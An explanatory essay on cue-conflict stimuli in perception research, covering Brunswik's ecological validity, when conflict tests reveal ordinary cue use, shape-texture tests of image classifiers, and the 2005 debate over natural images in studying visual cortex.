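# Natural and artificial stimuli in perception research, and what conflicting cues reveal about brains and neural networks

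## Cues, cue conflicts and what makes a stimulus natural

Humans and other animals perceive their surroundings by estimating features, such as the size of an object or the slope of the ground, from signals at their sense organs. Several signals usually provide information about the same feature, and each is imperfect. To learn which signals an observer uses and how much each counts, researchers often build a display in which two signals disagree and see which one the observer follows. Such displays are rare outside the laboratory, and psychologists and neuroscientists have long disagreed about how much they reveal about the perception of ordinary scenes. The same disagreement now extends to artificial neural networks, which researchers test with similarly contrived inputs.

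### Three cues to the slant of a table top

Suppose a person judges how steeply a tabletop slants away from them. Their two eyes see the table from slightly different positions, so the two images differ, and the pattern of these differences, called binocular disparity, depends on the slant. The texture of the wood grain also provides information, because marks of equal size project smaller and more compressed images the farther away they are. If the person lays a hand on the table, touch provides information about slant through the skin and the felt position of the wrist.

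A cue is a measurable signal that carries information about some property of the world. Disparity, texture and touch, for example, are cues to the slant of a table. A stimulus is congruent when its cues agree, as they nearly always do for a real table. In a cue conflict, two cues indicate different values of the same property (slants of 30 and 40 degrees) or different categories (the outline of one animal and the skin of another).

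Hillis, Watt and colleagues (2004), in *Slant from texture and disparity cues*, built conflicts of this sort by computer. The computer first projected an evenly textured plane, set at the slant that texture should indicate, to a point midway between the eyes. It then traced the lines of sight from that point back onto a second plane, set at the slant that disparity should indicate, and marked where each line landed. Finally, it projected the marked plane separately to each eye. The observer therefore received disparity from the second plane and a texture pattern consistent with the first. This procedure obeys the laws of optics, and a painter could create the same conflict by putting the same uneven pattern on a real board.

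Cues also differ in reliability. If an observer estimates the same slant many times from one cue alone, the estimates vary, and the cue's reliability is the inverse of their variance, r = 1/σ². Hillis and colleagues found that texture becomes more reliable as a surface slants more steeply. They also found that viewing distance does not affect texture's reliability, because a textured surface twice as large and twice as far away casts the same image. Disparity becomes less reliable with distance, because the same difference in depth produces a smaller difference between the two eyes' images.

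A cue can be reliable, in the sense of being consistent, and still be inaccurate. Touch is one way for an observer to discover this. Ernst, Banks and Bülthoff (2000), in *Touch can change visual slant perception*, reported that feeling a surface raises the weight of whichever visual slant cue agrees with touch, where a cue's weight is its share in the combined estimate. In *Reweighting visual cues by touch*, van Beers, van Mierlo and colleagues (2011) describe an experiment in which people tried to orient an object to match a slanted surface. When the object met the surface, the contact showed them whether they had the slant right, and the experimenters made this feedback agree with either the monocular or the binocular cues. After 52 conflict trials, the weight of the cue that agreed with the feedback had risen by 0.18 on average. Van Beers and colleagues conclude that the weights depend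 on accuracy as well as variance, unless touch had changed the reliability of the visual cues.

### Why small conflicts are ordinary

Every cue gives a noisy estimate, so even for an ordinary table top the estimates will hardly ever be identical. Suppose the true slant is S and the estimates from disparity and texture are S + e₁ and S + e₂, where the errors are independent and have mean zero and variances σ₁² and σ₂². Subtracting one estimate from the other cancels S and leaves e₁ − e₂, which has mean zero and variance σ₁² + σ₂².

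If the disparity estimate has a standard deviation of 3 degrees and the texture estimate has one of 4 degrees (figures chosen for easy arithmetic), the difference between them has a standard deviation of 5 degrees. When the errors follow a bell curve, the estimates differ by more than 5 degrees on about a third of glances at a congruent table, by more than 10 degrees on about one in twenty, and by more than 20 degrees on roughly one in sixteen thousand.

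If an experimenter builds a conflict of 5 degrees into the display, the discrepancies centre on 5 degrees instead of zero, but more than four in five still fall within 10 degrees, a limit that discrepancies from an ordinary table seldom exceed. A single glance therefore gives the observer little reason to suspect a conflict. A built-in conflict of 30 degrees does give reason for suspicion, because noise alone would almost never produce a discrepancy that large. Whether a conflict counts as small depends on the reliability of the cues as well as on the number of degrees. The same discrepancy may be unremarkable across a room, where disparity is a poor cue, but obvious at arm's length.

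Large cue conflicts also occur outside the laboratory. Converging lines usually come from parallel edges that recede into the distance, but they can also come from a trapezium-shaped object that faces the viewer squarely. Large conflicts are rare among solid objects within reach, but people in modern societies see them for hours every day in pictures. The perspective in a photograph of a street indicates hundreds of metres of depth, while disparity indicates a flat sheet of paper.

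### Five meanings of "natural"

Visual neuroscientists argued in 2005 over whether to study the brain with natural images. In such a debate, "natural" can mean at least five different things.

A stimulus may be natural because researchers sampled it from the observer's surroundings by a rule that did not favour the hypothesis under test, or because it matches the statistics of those surroundings, such as the tendency of neighbouring points in a scene to have similar brightness. Gathering such statistics requires extensive measurement. At the symposium recorded in the Vision Sciences Society's *Artifice versus realism as an experimental methodology* (2016), Wendy Adams described a public collection of indoor and outdoor scenes that pairs panoramic and stereoscopic images with laser measurements of distance, so researchers can relate what the eyes receive to the shapes that caused it.

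"Natural" may also mean physically possible, meaning that some arrangement of surfaces and lights could send the same signals to an observer who uses no special apparatus. Any still picture qualifies, because it can be printed. The definition excludes more when the stimulus involves both eyes. At the same Vision Sciences Society symposium, Jenny Read, who studies depth vision in praying mantises, discussed anti-correlated stereograms, pairs of images in which whatever is light for one eye is dark for the other. She wanted them because no ordinary scene produces them, and the mantis's response could help show whether its brain matches the two images by correlating them.

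A fourth meaning is familiarity, which depends on the observer's history. Someone who has taken part in a hundred experiments, for example, is very familiar with striped test patterns. Finally, a stimulus may be natural because its cues occur in their usual combination. Whether it is natural in this sense depends on the property the observer is judging. In a snapshot of a cat, the cues to what the animal is all indicate a cat, but the cues to depth conflict.

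The table applies these meanings to five stimuli shown on an ordinary flat screen. A grating is a pattern of parallel light and dark stripes. White noise is a field of dots, each with a random brightness. A photorealistic rendering is a computer simulation of how light would fall on a modelled scene. A style-transfer image combines the outlines of one picture with the texture of another.

| Stimulus | Sampled from the surroundings | Matches their statistics | Physically possible | Familiar | Cues in their usual combination |
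|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grating | No | No | Yes, as a printed card | Partly, from striped cloth or railings | Yes: the depth cues agree on a flat surface |
| White noise | No | No | Yes, as a printed card | Slightly, from television static | Yes: the depth cues agree on a flat surface |
| Photograph | Only if a sampling rule picked the scene | Roughly | Yes | Yes | For category yes, for depth no |
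| Photorealistic rendering | No | Only if the modelled scene does | Yes, if the program obeys optics | Usually | For category yes, for depth no |
| Style-transfer image | No | In part, through the borrowed texture | Yes, as a print | No | No: shape and texture indicate different categories |

The grating is a laboratory invention, but its depth cues agree and correctly indicate a flat striped surface. The photograph resembles the world in most respects, but not in depth. Hibbard, Hornsey and Asher (2022), in *Binocular Information Improves the Reliability and Consistency of Pictorial Relief*, note that disparity, the convergence of the eyes, the focus of the lens and the shifts that come with head movement carry no information about the scene in a photograph. When the viewer moves, the image changes as a flat surface would.

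Omitting binocular disparity from photographs affects how people perceive depth in them. Hibbard and colleagues showed eight people photographs of vegetables and plants, either to one eye or as a stereoscopic pair, and had them rotate a small ellipse until it seemed to lie flat on the surface of an object. They did this at 595 points across three photographs. With the stereoscopic pairs, they reported more depth, and their settings were more consistent both across repeats and between participants. Experimenters who use single photographs for realism therefore change the balance of cues found in an ordinary scene. Stereoscopic photographs restore disparity but introduce another mismatch, because the eyes turn towards the depicted object while the lenses focus on the screen.

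Photorealistic renderings usually aren't sampled from natural scenes, since somebody composes them, but they do give experimenters control over the causes of an image. David Brainard, another speaker at the Vision Sciences Society symposium, pointed out that an experimenter can change the simulated object or lamp and let the program compute the image, which is difficult with a photograph and meaningless with a grating.

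### Brunswik's ecological validity

The demand that experimenters sample their stimuli goes back to Egon Brunswik, a psychologist who worked in Vienna and later in California. He also coined the term ecological validity, giving it a more exact meaning than most people now do. In Brunswik's *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments* (1956), the ecological validity of a cue is its correlation with the property it signals, across situations in an organism's surroundings.

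One example is height in the picture, since distant objects tend to appear higher up in a view than near ones, with many exceptions. Brunswik's colleague Stanford Seidner picked random places in random pictures from a popular magazine and compared the places' real distances with their position and appearance on the page. The preliminary correlations with distance were roughly .6 for height in the picture, .4 for the number of items between two places and .2 for brightness. Brunswik expected these figures to be revised considerably, since each was based on 75 instances from 12 pictures.

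A cue's ecological validity is a property of the environment and does not depend on whether anyone uses the cue. Brunswik separated validity from use in his lens model, a diagram with the object on the left, the cues in the middle and the judgement on the right. The lines between object and cues represent ecological validities, and the lines between cues and judgement represent how the person uses the cues (Brunswik Society, 2025). Brunswik held that a well-adjusted organism should rely on cues in order of their validity.

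Today "ecological validity" usually refers to whether an experiment resembles real life or generalises to it. *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems* (Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020) traces this change of meaning to a confusion of two of Brunswik's ideas, and criticises researchers for dismissing studies as lacking ecological validity without defining the term or giving a way to measure it. The entry on the subject in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science is less critical, arguing that ideas evolve and that a change of meaning is not a fault in itself. That is fair as a point about language, but the newer meaning often leads only to a judgement about a study, without the number that the older meaning provides.

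People came to confuse ecological validity with representative design, Brunswik's proposal to sample test situations from the observer's environment as researchers sample subjects from a population. He thought psychologists applied a double standard to subjects and situations. One study of how well people judge personality used 323 judges but films of only 15 students, so its results supported general conclusions about judges but very few about the people they judge.

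Brunswik also objected to the way experiments alter correlations between variables. When an experimenter shows two lines at the same distance, their physical lengths are perfectly correlated with the lengths of their images in the eye, so no response can reveal which of these the observer is judging. Brunswik called this artificial tying. An experimenter who instead combines every value of one variable with every value of another forces their correlation to zero, which he called artificial untying. A cue-conflict experiment unties cues in much the same way. This lets researchers distinguish the cues' effects, but it also removes the relation between the cues to which the observer has presumably adapted.

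### The size-constancy survey of 1944

Brunswik tried out his proposal in a study of size constancy, the ability to see an object's real size even though its image in the eye shrinks with distance. A recorder accompanied a university student and stopped her at random during her daily routine. Each time, she wrote down the size of whatever extent she was attending to. She gave several estimates, including the object's real size and the size it would have in a picture, and also judged its distance. The recorder then measured the sizes and distances.

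This produced 174 situations, and Brunswik analysed the 93 where the extent lay at right angles to the line of sight. Judged and real size correlated at about .99 on a logarithmic scale, which was used because the largest extent was about 100,000 times the smallest. When the student tried to judge picture size instead, her estimates correlated with retinal image size at between .57 and .85, and some were wrong by a factor of ten.

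The correlation of .99 somewhat overstates her accuracy, because a correlation over so wide a range can stay high despite large errors. Brunswik noted that some of her estimates of real size were off by a factor of three or four. For the 59 objects larger than 10 centimetres, the correlation was still .95. The recorder made independent estimates before measuring and did about as well, but two people are weak evidence for claims about people in general. Brunswik had in effect reversed the usual imbalance by studying many situations and very few subjects.

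The survey also shows how much the correlation between a cue and a property depends on the sample. Real size and retinal size correlated at .70 across all 93 objects but at only .14 among the larger ones. An ecological validity therefore means little without a specified population of situations to which it applies.

The survey could not establish how the student made her judgments. She had overlap, perspective, shading, disparity and many other cues to go on, all varying together as they normally do. Brunswik put off the question of which distance cues were effective, but suggested that one might photograph each situation from where the subject stood and analyse the pictures. When he later wanted to compare the use of distance cues with Seidner's validities, he had no representative data, so he borrowed the results of a laboratory study that Schriever had published in 1925. Schriever had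 set the cues against one another in specially designed stereoscopic drawings, and found that overlap was the most powerful cue and that disparity only just matched perspective and shading together.

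## What must be true for a conflict test to reveal ordinary cue use

When Brunswik borrowed Schriever's results, he used a conflict test to answer a question about scenes in which the cues agree. That step is sound only if four things are true:

1. The experimenter changed the intended cues and nothing else that the observer uses.
2. The observer processes the conflict stimulus in the same way as congruent ones.
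3. The recorded response reflects the quantity that the experimenter wants to know.
4. The result extends to the range of inputs that the observer ordinarily meets.

Careful experimental control does not guarantee all of this. An experimenter who sets the cues by computer and shows the displays in random order can be confident that the change in the display caused the change in the response. This is called internal validity. Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel (2025), in *The necessity of construct and external validity for deductive causal inference*, argue that deducing a causal conclusion also requires assumptions about construct validity (whether the researchers manipulated and measured what they think they did) and external validity (whether the result holds beyond the experiment).

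A very simple classifier helps to show what can go wrong. It receives two cues, a and b, each equal to +1 or −1, and has to report whether an object belongs to category +1 or category −1. Its rule is

answer = sign(0.6a + 0.4b),

where "sign" means +1 for a positive total and −1 for a negative one. In ordinary inputs the two cues always agree and are always right, so the classifier makes no mistakes. An experimenter who cannot see the rule now makes the cues disagree. With a = +1 and b = −1 the total is 0.2, and with the values swapped it is −0.2, so the answer matches a every time. The experimenter concludes that the classifier gives a more weight than b, and in this case the conclusion is correct.

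### A third cue that moves with the first

Suppose instead that the classifier also uses a third cue, c, which the experimenter has not noticed, with the rule sign(0.3a + 0.4b + 0.3c). In ordinary inputs all three cues agree. If the method of making conflicts changes c along with a, the total under conflict is again 0.2 or −0.2, and the answer matches a every time. The experimenter draws the same conclusion as before, but now it is false, because b has more weight than a. A method that changed c along with b would make the answer match b every time.

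*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) criticises a well-known test for image classifiers in this way. In that test, Robert Geirhos and colleagues combined the shape of one category with the texture of another and recorded which category a network named. Burgert and colleagues point out that the borrowed textures also carried colour and pieces of outline. The texture filled the background as well as the object, so it covered more of the image than the shape did. A network that names the texture category may therefore be responding to colour, to fragments of shape or to the area the texture covers.

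### A classifier that changes its rule

A second classifier uses the same rule as the first, sign(0.6a + 0.4b), except when a and b have opposite signs. It then ignores a and answers with the sign of b. On ordinary inputs, where the cues agree, the two classifiers compute the same sum. In a conflict test, the second classifier follows b every time, so the experimenter concludes that b has the greater weight, even though a has 60% of the weight whenever the cues agree. The conflict test triggers a rule that never operates on ordinary inputs, so its results don't show how the classifier weighs cues that agree.

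Such a system is plausible. A navigator might average two estimates of a ship's position when they roughly agree, but rely only on the one taken from a lighthouse when they are miles apart.

Responses sometimes show signs that a conflict stimulus has disrupted ordinary processing. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave the images from Geirhos's test to convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier, and let them choose among all the labels they had learned. On average, the networks named the shape category for 4% of the images and the texture category for 21%. They named neither for at least three-quarters of the images, which gives little reason to assume that they process these images like ordinary photographs. Slow or erratic responses from a human observer would raise a similar doubt. But the absence of such signs proves little,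 because the second classifier answers conflict stimuli without any hesitation or error that an experimenter could detect.

Making the display more lifelike will not necessarily help. Berkowitz and Donnerstein, in *External validity is more than skin deep* (1982), argue from experiments on aggression that generalisation depends on the meaning people give to the laboratory setting and their actions there, not on how closely the setting resembles everyday life. Much of depth perception probably depends less on such meanings than aggression does. Still, a crude display may engage the same processes as a real table, and a very realistic one may not if its cues disagree too much.

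### Weight, preference and removal loss

Even when processing stays the same, a response may not measure what the experimenter wants to know. Researchers can measure at least three different things about a cue: its weight in the combined estimate; preference under conflict, which is how often the answer matches that cue when another cue disagrees; and removal loss, which is how much accuracy falls when the experimenter removes only that cue.

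The first classifier weights a and b 60 to 40, but it follows a in every conflict. The total is 0.4b without a and 0.6a without b. Either has the correct sign, so the removal loss is zero for both cues. With both cues removed, the classifier can only guess, so the zero losses do not show that it uses neither.

All-or-nothing conflicts reveal only which weight is larger. Weights of 51 to 49 or 99 to 1 would produce the same answers as 60 to 40. An experimenter who could vary the strength of a cue could also find the ratio of the weights. With b fixed at −1, the answer changes from −1 to +1 as a rises past two-thirds, because 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4. From that switching point, the experimenter can infer that b has two-thirds of the weight of a. Perception researchers do something similar when they measure weights with small conflicts.

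Real observers are also noisy. Suppose we add a random error, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero, to the first classifier's total on each trial before it responds. The table shows the results for two amounts of noise, alongside those for the noiseless classifiers.

| System | Weights when cues agree (a : b) | Conflict answers that match a | Accuracy lost without a | Accuracy lost without b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
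| First classifier | 60 : 40 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Second classifier | 60 : 40 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| First classifier, noise with standard deviation 0.2 | 60 : 40 | 84% | 2 points | 0.1 points |
| First classifier, noise with standard deviation 0.4 | 60 : 40 | 69% | 15 points | 6 points |

Two people who follow cue a in 84% and 69% of conflicts may still give it the same weight, since the two noisy classifiers differ in the same way with identical weights. The weights matter when there is noise, because the 60 to 40 split then determines which cue the classifier would do worst without, for instance when mist hides one of them. In the noiseless classifiers, the split never affects an ordinary answer.

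Removal tests also assume that removing a cue leaves processing unchanged. The table assumes that the second classifier doesn't count a missing cue as a disagreement. If it treated a zero as disagreeing with a one, it would switch to b whenever either cue was missing. Removing a would then not reduce its accuracy, but removing b would force it to guess, even though a has more weight in ordinary inputs.

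Burgert and colleagues distinguish preference under conflict from reliance in ordinary recognition, as do Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*. Burgert and colleagues note that a cue may determine the response to a conflict because it is conspicuous, without being the more predictive cue, and they propose measuring reliance by suppressing one feature at a time. Jiang and colleagues accept the distinction but point out that a large fall in accuracy after suppression may mean either that the network relies heavily on the suppressed feature or that the procedure destroyed much of the category information. It is easy to set either cue to exactly zero in the toy classifiers, but in a photograph there is no obvious way to choose an amount of blur that damages texture as much as a given amount of warping damages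 shape.

The methods used to collect and score answers can also mislead. In the human half of Geirhos's test, people answered by clicking on category icons. Burgert and colleagues observe that these icons showed silhouettes, which may have nudged unsure participants towards the shape category. Kim and colleagues object to scoring preference as a ratio, because a network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that identifies 80% and 20%. A network can also raise its shape-preference score just by getting worse at identifying textures.

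### From one display to the range of ordinary scenes

An experimenter can satisfy the first three premises and still measure a weight that applies to only one kind of scene. If weights follow reliability, disparity will get more weight in a conflict test with a gently sloping surface at arm's length than it would for a steep roof across the street. Hillis and colleagues' findings imply that texture is more reliable for the roof and disparity less so. More trials with the same surface would make the estimate more precise, but would not make it apply to the roof. If the experimenter sampled situations as Brunswik proposed, the average weight would describe a known population of scenes.

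Berkowitz and Donnerstein treat whether a laboratory result extends to other settings as an empirical question, which seems right. But an experimenter who could measure cue weights directly in ordinary scenes would not need a conflict test, so the evidence usually has to be less direct. For example, an experimenter can test whether the weights measured in conflicts predict how accurate people are with stimuli whose cues agree.

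Reiss (2018) argues in *Against external validity* that the usual way of framing the problem of external validity encourages bad reasoning. He objects to establishing a claim in an experimental system first and only then asking whether it also holds in the system of interest. Following his criticism, cue researchers might start with the claim about ordinary scenes and ask what evidence would bear on it. A conflict result would then be one piece of evidence, alongside measurements of the scenes themselves and of performance when the cues agree.

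### Testing a theory instead of copying life

Mitchell (2012) observes that researchers often respond to doubts about artificial experiments by running field studies, or by arguing that even a highly artificial experiment can advance a theory that explains behaviour elsewhere. The psychologist Douglas Mook made the best-known case for the second response in *In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983), arguing that many investigators never intend to generalise from the laboratory to the world. They may instead want to test a theory's prediction in the laboratory, or to show that something can occur, even if it rarely does. When they do generalise, the artificial setting may strengthen the conclusion.

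Conflict stimuli are well suited to testing theories. If people judged slant from disparity alone, changing the texture would not change their judgements. A shift towards the slant indicated by texture therefore counts against that theory, even if no such surface exists outside the laboratory.

In *Science, Ecological Validity and Experimentation*, Chow (1987) thought that Mook might have conceded too much, because an artificial observation may be what a test needs. Suppose one person says a road is wet because it rained, and another says somebody washed it. Wet streets in a nearby town resemble the wet road more than wet leaves at the top of a ten-metre tree do. Chow argued that either theory could explain the streets, but that rain explains the leaves much more readily than washing does. The example is slightly unfair, because washing is an unlikely explanation for wet streets across a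 whole town, but the reasoning applies well to cues. A classifier that weights two cues 60 to 40 and one that weights them 40 to 60 both give the right answer on ordinary inputs, where the cues agree, so it takes an input with conflicting cues to tell them apart.

Chow also describes a 1969 experiment by Sternberg on how people search their memory. People memorised one, two or four digits, then saw a single digit and reported whether it was among them. If people check all the memorised digits at once, response times should not depend on how many there are. If they check one digit at a time and stop at a match, times should rise with the number of digits, but only half as steeply when the digit is on the list as when it isn't, because on average the match comes about halfway through. If they always check every digit, one at a time, times should rise equally steeply in both cases. Hardly anyone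 does this task in daily life, but its results can distinguish these three theories when observations of ordinary remembering can't.

Even under Mook's defence, some of the four premises are still needed. An experimenter who only wants to test a theory need not claim that the result extends to the range of ordinary scenes, but a hidden third cue or a misleading response would still invalidate the test. Whether the experimenter must also assume unchanged processing depends on what the theory covers. For example, the second classifier's behaviour refutes the theory that it uses one fixed pair of weights for every input, but is compatible with the theory that it uses weights of 60 to 40 when the cues agree.

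In a similar dispute, some experimental economists hold that they can ignore external validity as long as an experiment closely follows a theoretical model. Bardsley (2010), in *Sociality and external validity in experimental economics*, replies that this "mistakes the model for the theory". In cue research, the model might be a formula for averaging two numbers, while the theory is that people perceive slant by doing something like this averaging. A laboratory task could fit the formula perfectly without engaging the processes the theory is about.

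Mook's defence does not cover every use of experiments. *Promises and Perils of Experimentation*, an article in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, accepts that a theory test need not be externally valid, but argues that external validity matters when researchers use experiments to document phenomena, develop theories or advise policymakers. Its main concern is theories that researchers develop from phenomena their own experiments have produced. If vision scientists built a theory of cue combination entirely from conflict displays and then tested it on more conflict displays, the theory might fit the data very well and still fail to describe how people see an ordinary table.

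*A New Way to Think About Internal and External Validity*, in the same journal, argues that there is no trade-off between the two kinds of validity in the more important senses of the terms, despite the common assumption that an experimenter must trade control for generality. It argues that they rise and fall together when researchers concentrate on the underlying theory. For cues, the argument is plausible when the theory specifies what the weights depend on. If the weights depend on reliability, an experimenter who measures them at one distance can predict how they will change at another, and then check. Schriever's ranking of the cues in one set of drawings does not, by itself, yield such a prediction.

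## The argument over natural images in visual neuroscience

In December 2005, *Nature Neuroscience* published two opposing essays on how to study vision. Felsen and Dan (2005), in *A natural approach to studying vision*, called natural stimuli "vital" for understanding how the brain processes visual input. Rust and Movshon (2005), in *In praise of artifice*, wrote that using photographs and films of natural scenes as the main stimuli was "so fraught with difficulty that it is not useful". The argument was mostly about the primary visual cortex, or V1, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes.

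The two sides had the same goal. Dan and Rust had both co-written *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?*, a review by Carandini, Demb and colleagues published a month earlier. It held that scientists will know what the visual system does when they can predict its responses to any stimulus, including those found in nature. The two sides disagreed about which stimuli would make those predictions possible.

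### Receptive fields, gratings and white noise

A neuron in V1 responds to light in only a small part of the visual field, and its response depends on the pattern of light there. Physiologists describe this with a receptive field, which in the simplest models is a map of weights. The model multiplies the brightness at each point by the weight for that point, adds up the results and converts the total into a rate of firing:

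rate = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ).

Here each x is the brightness at one point relative to the average, each w is a weight, and f is a function that, among other things, turns negative totals into zero, because a neuron's firing rate can't be negative. If the weights are positive along a vertical strip and negative on either side of it, the neuron fires most for a light vertical bar on a dark background.

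Physiologists have two common ways of finding out what a neuron responds to most strongly. They can show it gratings, changing the width, angle or speed of the stripes and counting spikes each time. Or they can show it white noise and average the frames that came just before a spike. Points that don't affect the neuron are light as often as dark in those frames, so they average out to grey, and the pattern that remains estimates the neuron's weights. This average is called the spike-triggered average, and the general approach is reverse correlation.

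Carandini and colleagues describe a model built from the responses of a neuron in a guinea pig's retina to 100 seconds of randomly flickering light. The model worked very well on a new stretch of flicker, accounting for 81% of the variance in the neuron's firing rate. But they warn that it would quickly get worse if almost anything about the flicker changed. At higher contrast, for example, the neuron becomes less sensitive and responds to a shorter stretch of the recent past, so the model's weights would have to change, and in a film of a natural scene the contrast changes all the time.

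### The unexplained 85%

Bruno Olshausen and David Field made the best-known case that simple stimuli had left much of V1 unexplained, first in a book chapter and then in a 2005 article, *How Close Are We to Understanding V1?* In *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, lecture slides that accompanied the chapter, Olshausen listed five problems: biased sampling of neurons, biased stimuli, biased theories, neglect of context, and "ecological deviance".

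An experimenter who lowers an electrode into the cortex tends to notice neurons that produce large signals, respond to the stimuli on the screen and fire often, which makes the recorded neurons a biased sample. Suppose firing rates across V1 follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one spike per second, and the experimenter overlooks every neuron that fires less often than that. The experimenter then misses 63% of the neurons, and the rest average two spikes per second, twice the true mean. Olshausen estimated that physiologists miss 50% to 60% of V1 neurons because they fire rarely, another 5% to 10% because their signals are small and 5% to 10% because they don't respond to the stimuli. Allowing for overlap, he considered 40% a generous estimate of the share of the population that physiologists had adequately sampled.

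In *What the other 85% of V1 is doing*, a later version of the lecture, Olshausen multiplied this figure, 0.4, by an estimate that models explain 30% to 40% of the variance in the responses of the neurons physiologists do study. The result is 0.12 to 0.16, which leaves roughly 85% of V1's function unexplained.

The number is only a rough guide, and much of it has little to do with the choice of stimuli. Electrodes miss neurons whose signals are too small to pick up, whether the stimulus is a grating or a natural image. Natural images would help only with neurons that are quiet because experiments haven't included the stimuli they respond to. Olshausen also cited a finding that the ongoing activity of surrounding neurons can account for 80% of the variability in a V1 neuron's responses. If so, a model whose only input is the image will predict single responses poorly, even for natural images,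 although averaging over repeated presentations reduces this problem.

The more direct argument is that artificial stimuli are a biased selection of possible images. A patch of image only eight pixels wide and eight high, with 64 shades of grey, can take 2³⁸⁴ different forms, a number with 116 digits. Nobody can test them all, and bars, spots and gratings are a very small selection. Natural images are a very small selection too. The reason to prefer them is a long-standing assumption, described by Simoncelli and Olshausen (2001), that neurons are adapted to the signals they receive, through evolution, through development and from moment to moment. If that is right, natural images include those that the neurons are suited to.

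A narrow choice of stimuli may also affect the categories scientists use. Physiologists divide V1 neurons into simple cells, which respond to a light or dark bar only at particular positions, and complex cells, which still respond when the bar's position changes. Olshausen asked whether these are real types or a result of stimulating neurons with bars.

He also emphasised context. He cited an experiment by Knierim and Van Essen in which surrounding a short line with a texture of other lines reduced the responses of 122 V1 neurons by 34% on average, even though the texture lay outside their receptive fields. Vinje and Gallant used films that simulated natural viewing. When they enlarged the film to four times the diameter of the receptive field, each spike carried 1.85 times as much information about the film on average. An experimenter who shows only a small patch, natural or not, would miss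 both effects. But Knierim and Van Essen found theirs with artificial lines, so context effects alone aren't a reason to use photographs.

Felsen and Dan argue that to understand how neural circuits process the stimuli an animal meets, scientists need to know both what those stimuli are like and how neurons respond to them. Most ideas about sensory processing came from simple stimuli that vary along a few dimensions, and a growing number of researchers doubted that this approach was enough by itself. This is a more modest claim than the 85% claim, and it allows researchers to keep using gratings.

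### What bars and gratings had already revealed

Rust and Movshon thought the enthusiasm for natural images came from two mistaken beliefs. One was that forty years of work had failed to capture important aspects of V1, and the other was that simple stimuli were to blame.

Rust and Movshon began with the models of about 1985. In these models, a simple cell had one set of weights followed by a threshold. A complex cell had two sets, offset so that one responds where the other does not. Squaring the two weighted sums and adding them made the cell's response similar for light and dark bars and for slightly different positions. According to Rust and Movshon, these models gave a credible account of responses to bars, gratings, checkerboards, random dots and even photographs.

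The models also failed in several ways, and physiologists had added five kinds of mechanism to deal with the failures:

- Many neurons need more than one or two sets of weights, and more flexible ways of combining the totals.
- Three "gain controls" adjust a neuron's responses to the average brightness, the contrast and the timing of what is on the screen.
- A neuron's responses change after it has seen high contrast for a while.
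- Stimuli outside the receptive field can suppress the response.
- Over periods shorter than about 50 milliseconds, the timing of spikes is less random than the old models assumed.

Rust and Movshon pointed out that scientists had discovered all of these with synthetic stimuli, not natural ones. They added that nobody had shown the enlarged model failing to capture a V1 response to a natural stimulus.

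The historical claim is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that gratings can reveal only what gratings contain, but it is weaker as a comparison of the two methods. If most experiments used simple stimuli, as Felsen and Dan say, most discoveries would have come from simple stimuli even if natural ones were just as good. The second claim has a larger problem, which Rust and Movshon themselves described. Physiologists had discovered the parts of the enlarged model separately, and no technique could measure all of them in a single neuron. Since nobody could fit the whole model to a cell, nobody could show whether it worked on natural images.

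### How correlated features mislead reverse correlation

Rust and Movshon's main technical objection is that features of natural images occur together, so an experimenter may be unable to tell which feature made a neuron fire.

Suppose a neuron fires whenever patch A of an image is light and never when it is dark. The neighbouring patch, B, has no effect. To map the neuron's receptive field, an experimenter scores light patches as +1 and dark ones as −1, then averages each patch's scores over all the images that made the neuron fire. In white noise, A and B are independent, so the averages are correctly 1 for A and 0 for B. In natural images, neighbouring patches usually have similar brightness. If A and B match in 90% of images, the averages are 1 for A and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for B, so the receptive field seems to cover both patches.

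In this case she can correct the error. The correlation between A and B is also 0.8, so a neuron with a weight of 1 on A and 0 on B would produce exactly these averages, and no other pair of weights would. For a whole image, the correction multiplies the spike-triggered average by the inverse of the matrix of correlations between points. She loses some precision, because she can only use the 10% of images in which A and B differ to work out which one matters. White noise avoids this loss by breaking the natural link between neighbours, which Brunswik would have called artificial untying.

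The correction works because the response depends on a weighted sum of the two scores. Now consider a neuron that fires for a bar at a certain spot whether the bar is light or dark, roughly as a complex cell does. In natural scenes, bars often lie in busy surroundings such as grass, while spots without bars often lie in plain ones such as sky. An experimenter might collect 200 images like these:

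| At the spot | Images with busy surroundings | Images with plain surroundings | Does the neuron fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light bar | 45 | 5 | Yes |
| Dark bar | 45 | 5 | Yes |
| No bar | 10 | 90 | No |

She scores a light bar as +1, a dark bar as −1 and no bar as 0, then fits the neuron's spike count with a weighted sum of this score and the busyness of the surroundings. The bar score gets a weight of zero because light and dark bars produce the same number of spikes and cancel out. The surroundings get a large weight because the neuron fires for 90 of the 100 busy images and only 10 of the 100 plain ones. Correcting for correlations changes nothing, because busy surroundings contain as many light bars as dark ones, which leaves the bar score uncorrelated with busyness. She concludes that the neuron responds to busy surroundings, although they have no effect on it.

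If she had included the square of the bar score in her model, the model would have given all the weight to the square and none to the surroundings. But she would have to know or guess that the neuron works this way. With artificial images in which bars and surroundings vary independently, her first analysis would have given zero weight to both. She would still have missed the effect of the bar and left many spikes unexplained, but she would not have wrongly attributed them to the surroundings.

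This is why Rust and Movshon say that removing the effect of correlations is straightforward for a simple system but requires assumptions when the system's structure is unknown. They don't claim to know how serious the difficulty is in practice, and think it worth finding out by experiment.

### What a failed prediction means

David, Vinje and Gallant had applied reverse correlation to natural films, but explained only a small part of the variance in V1 responses. Some scientists took results like this as evidence of deep gaps in what they knew about V1. Rust and Movshon attributed the poor results to the models being fitted. Reverse correlation always fits a particular model, and in most cases this was a version of the 1985 model, without gain controls, adaptation or suppression from outside the receptive field. Natural films engage most or all of these mechanisms, so a model without them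 should do badly.

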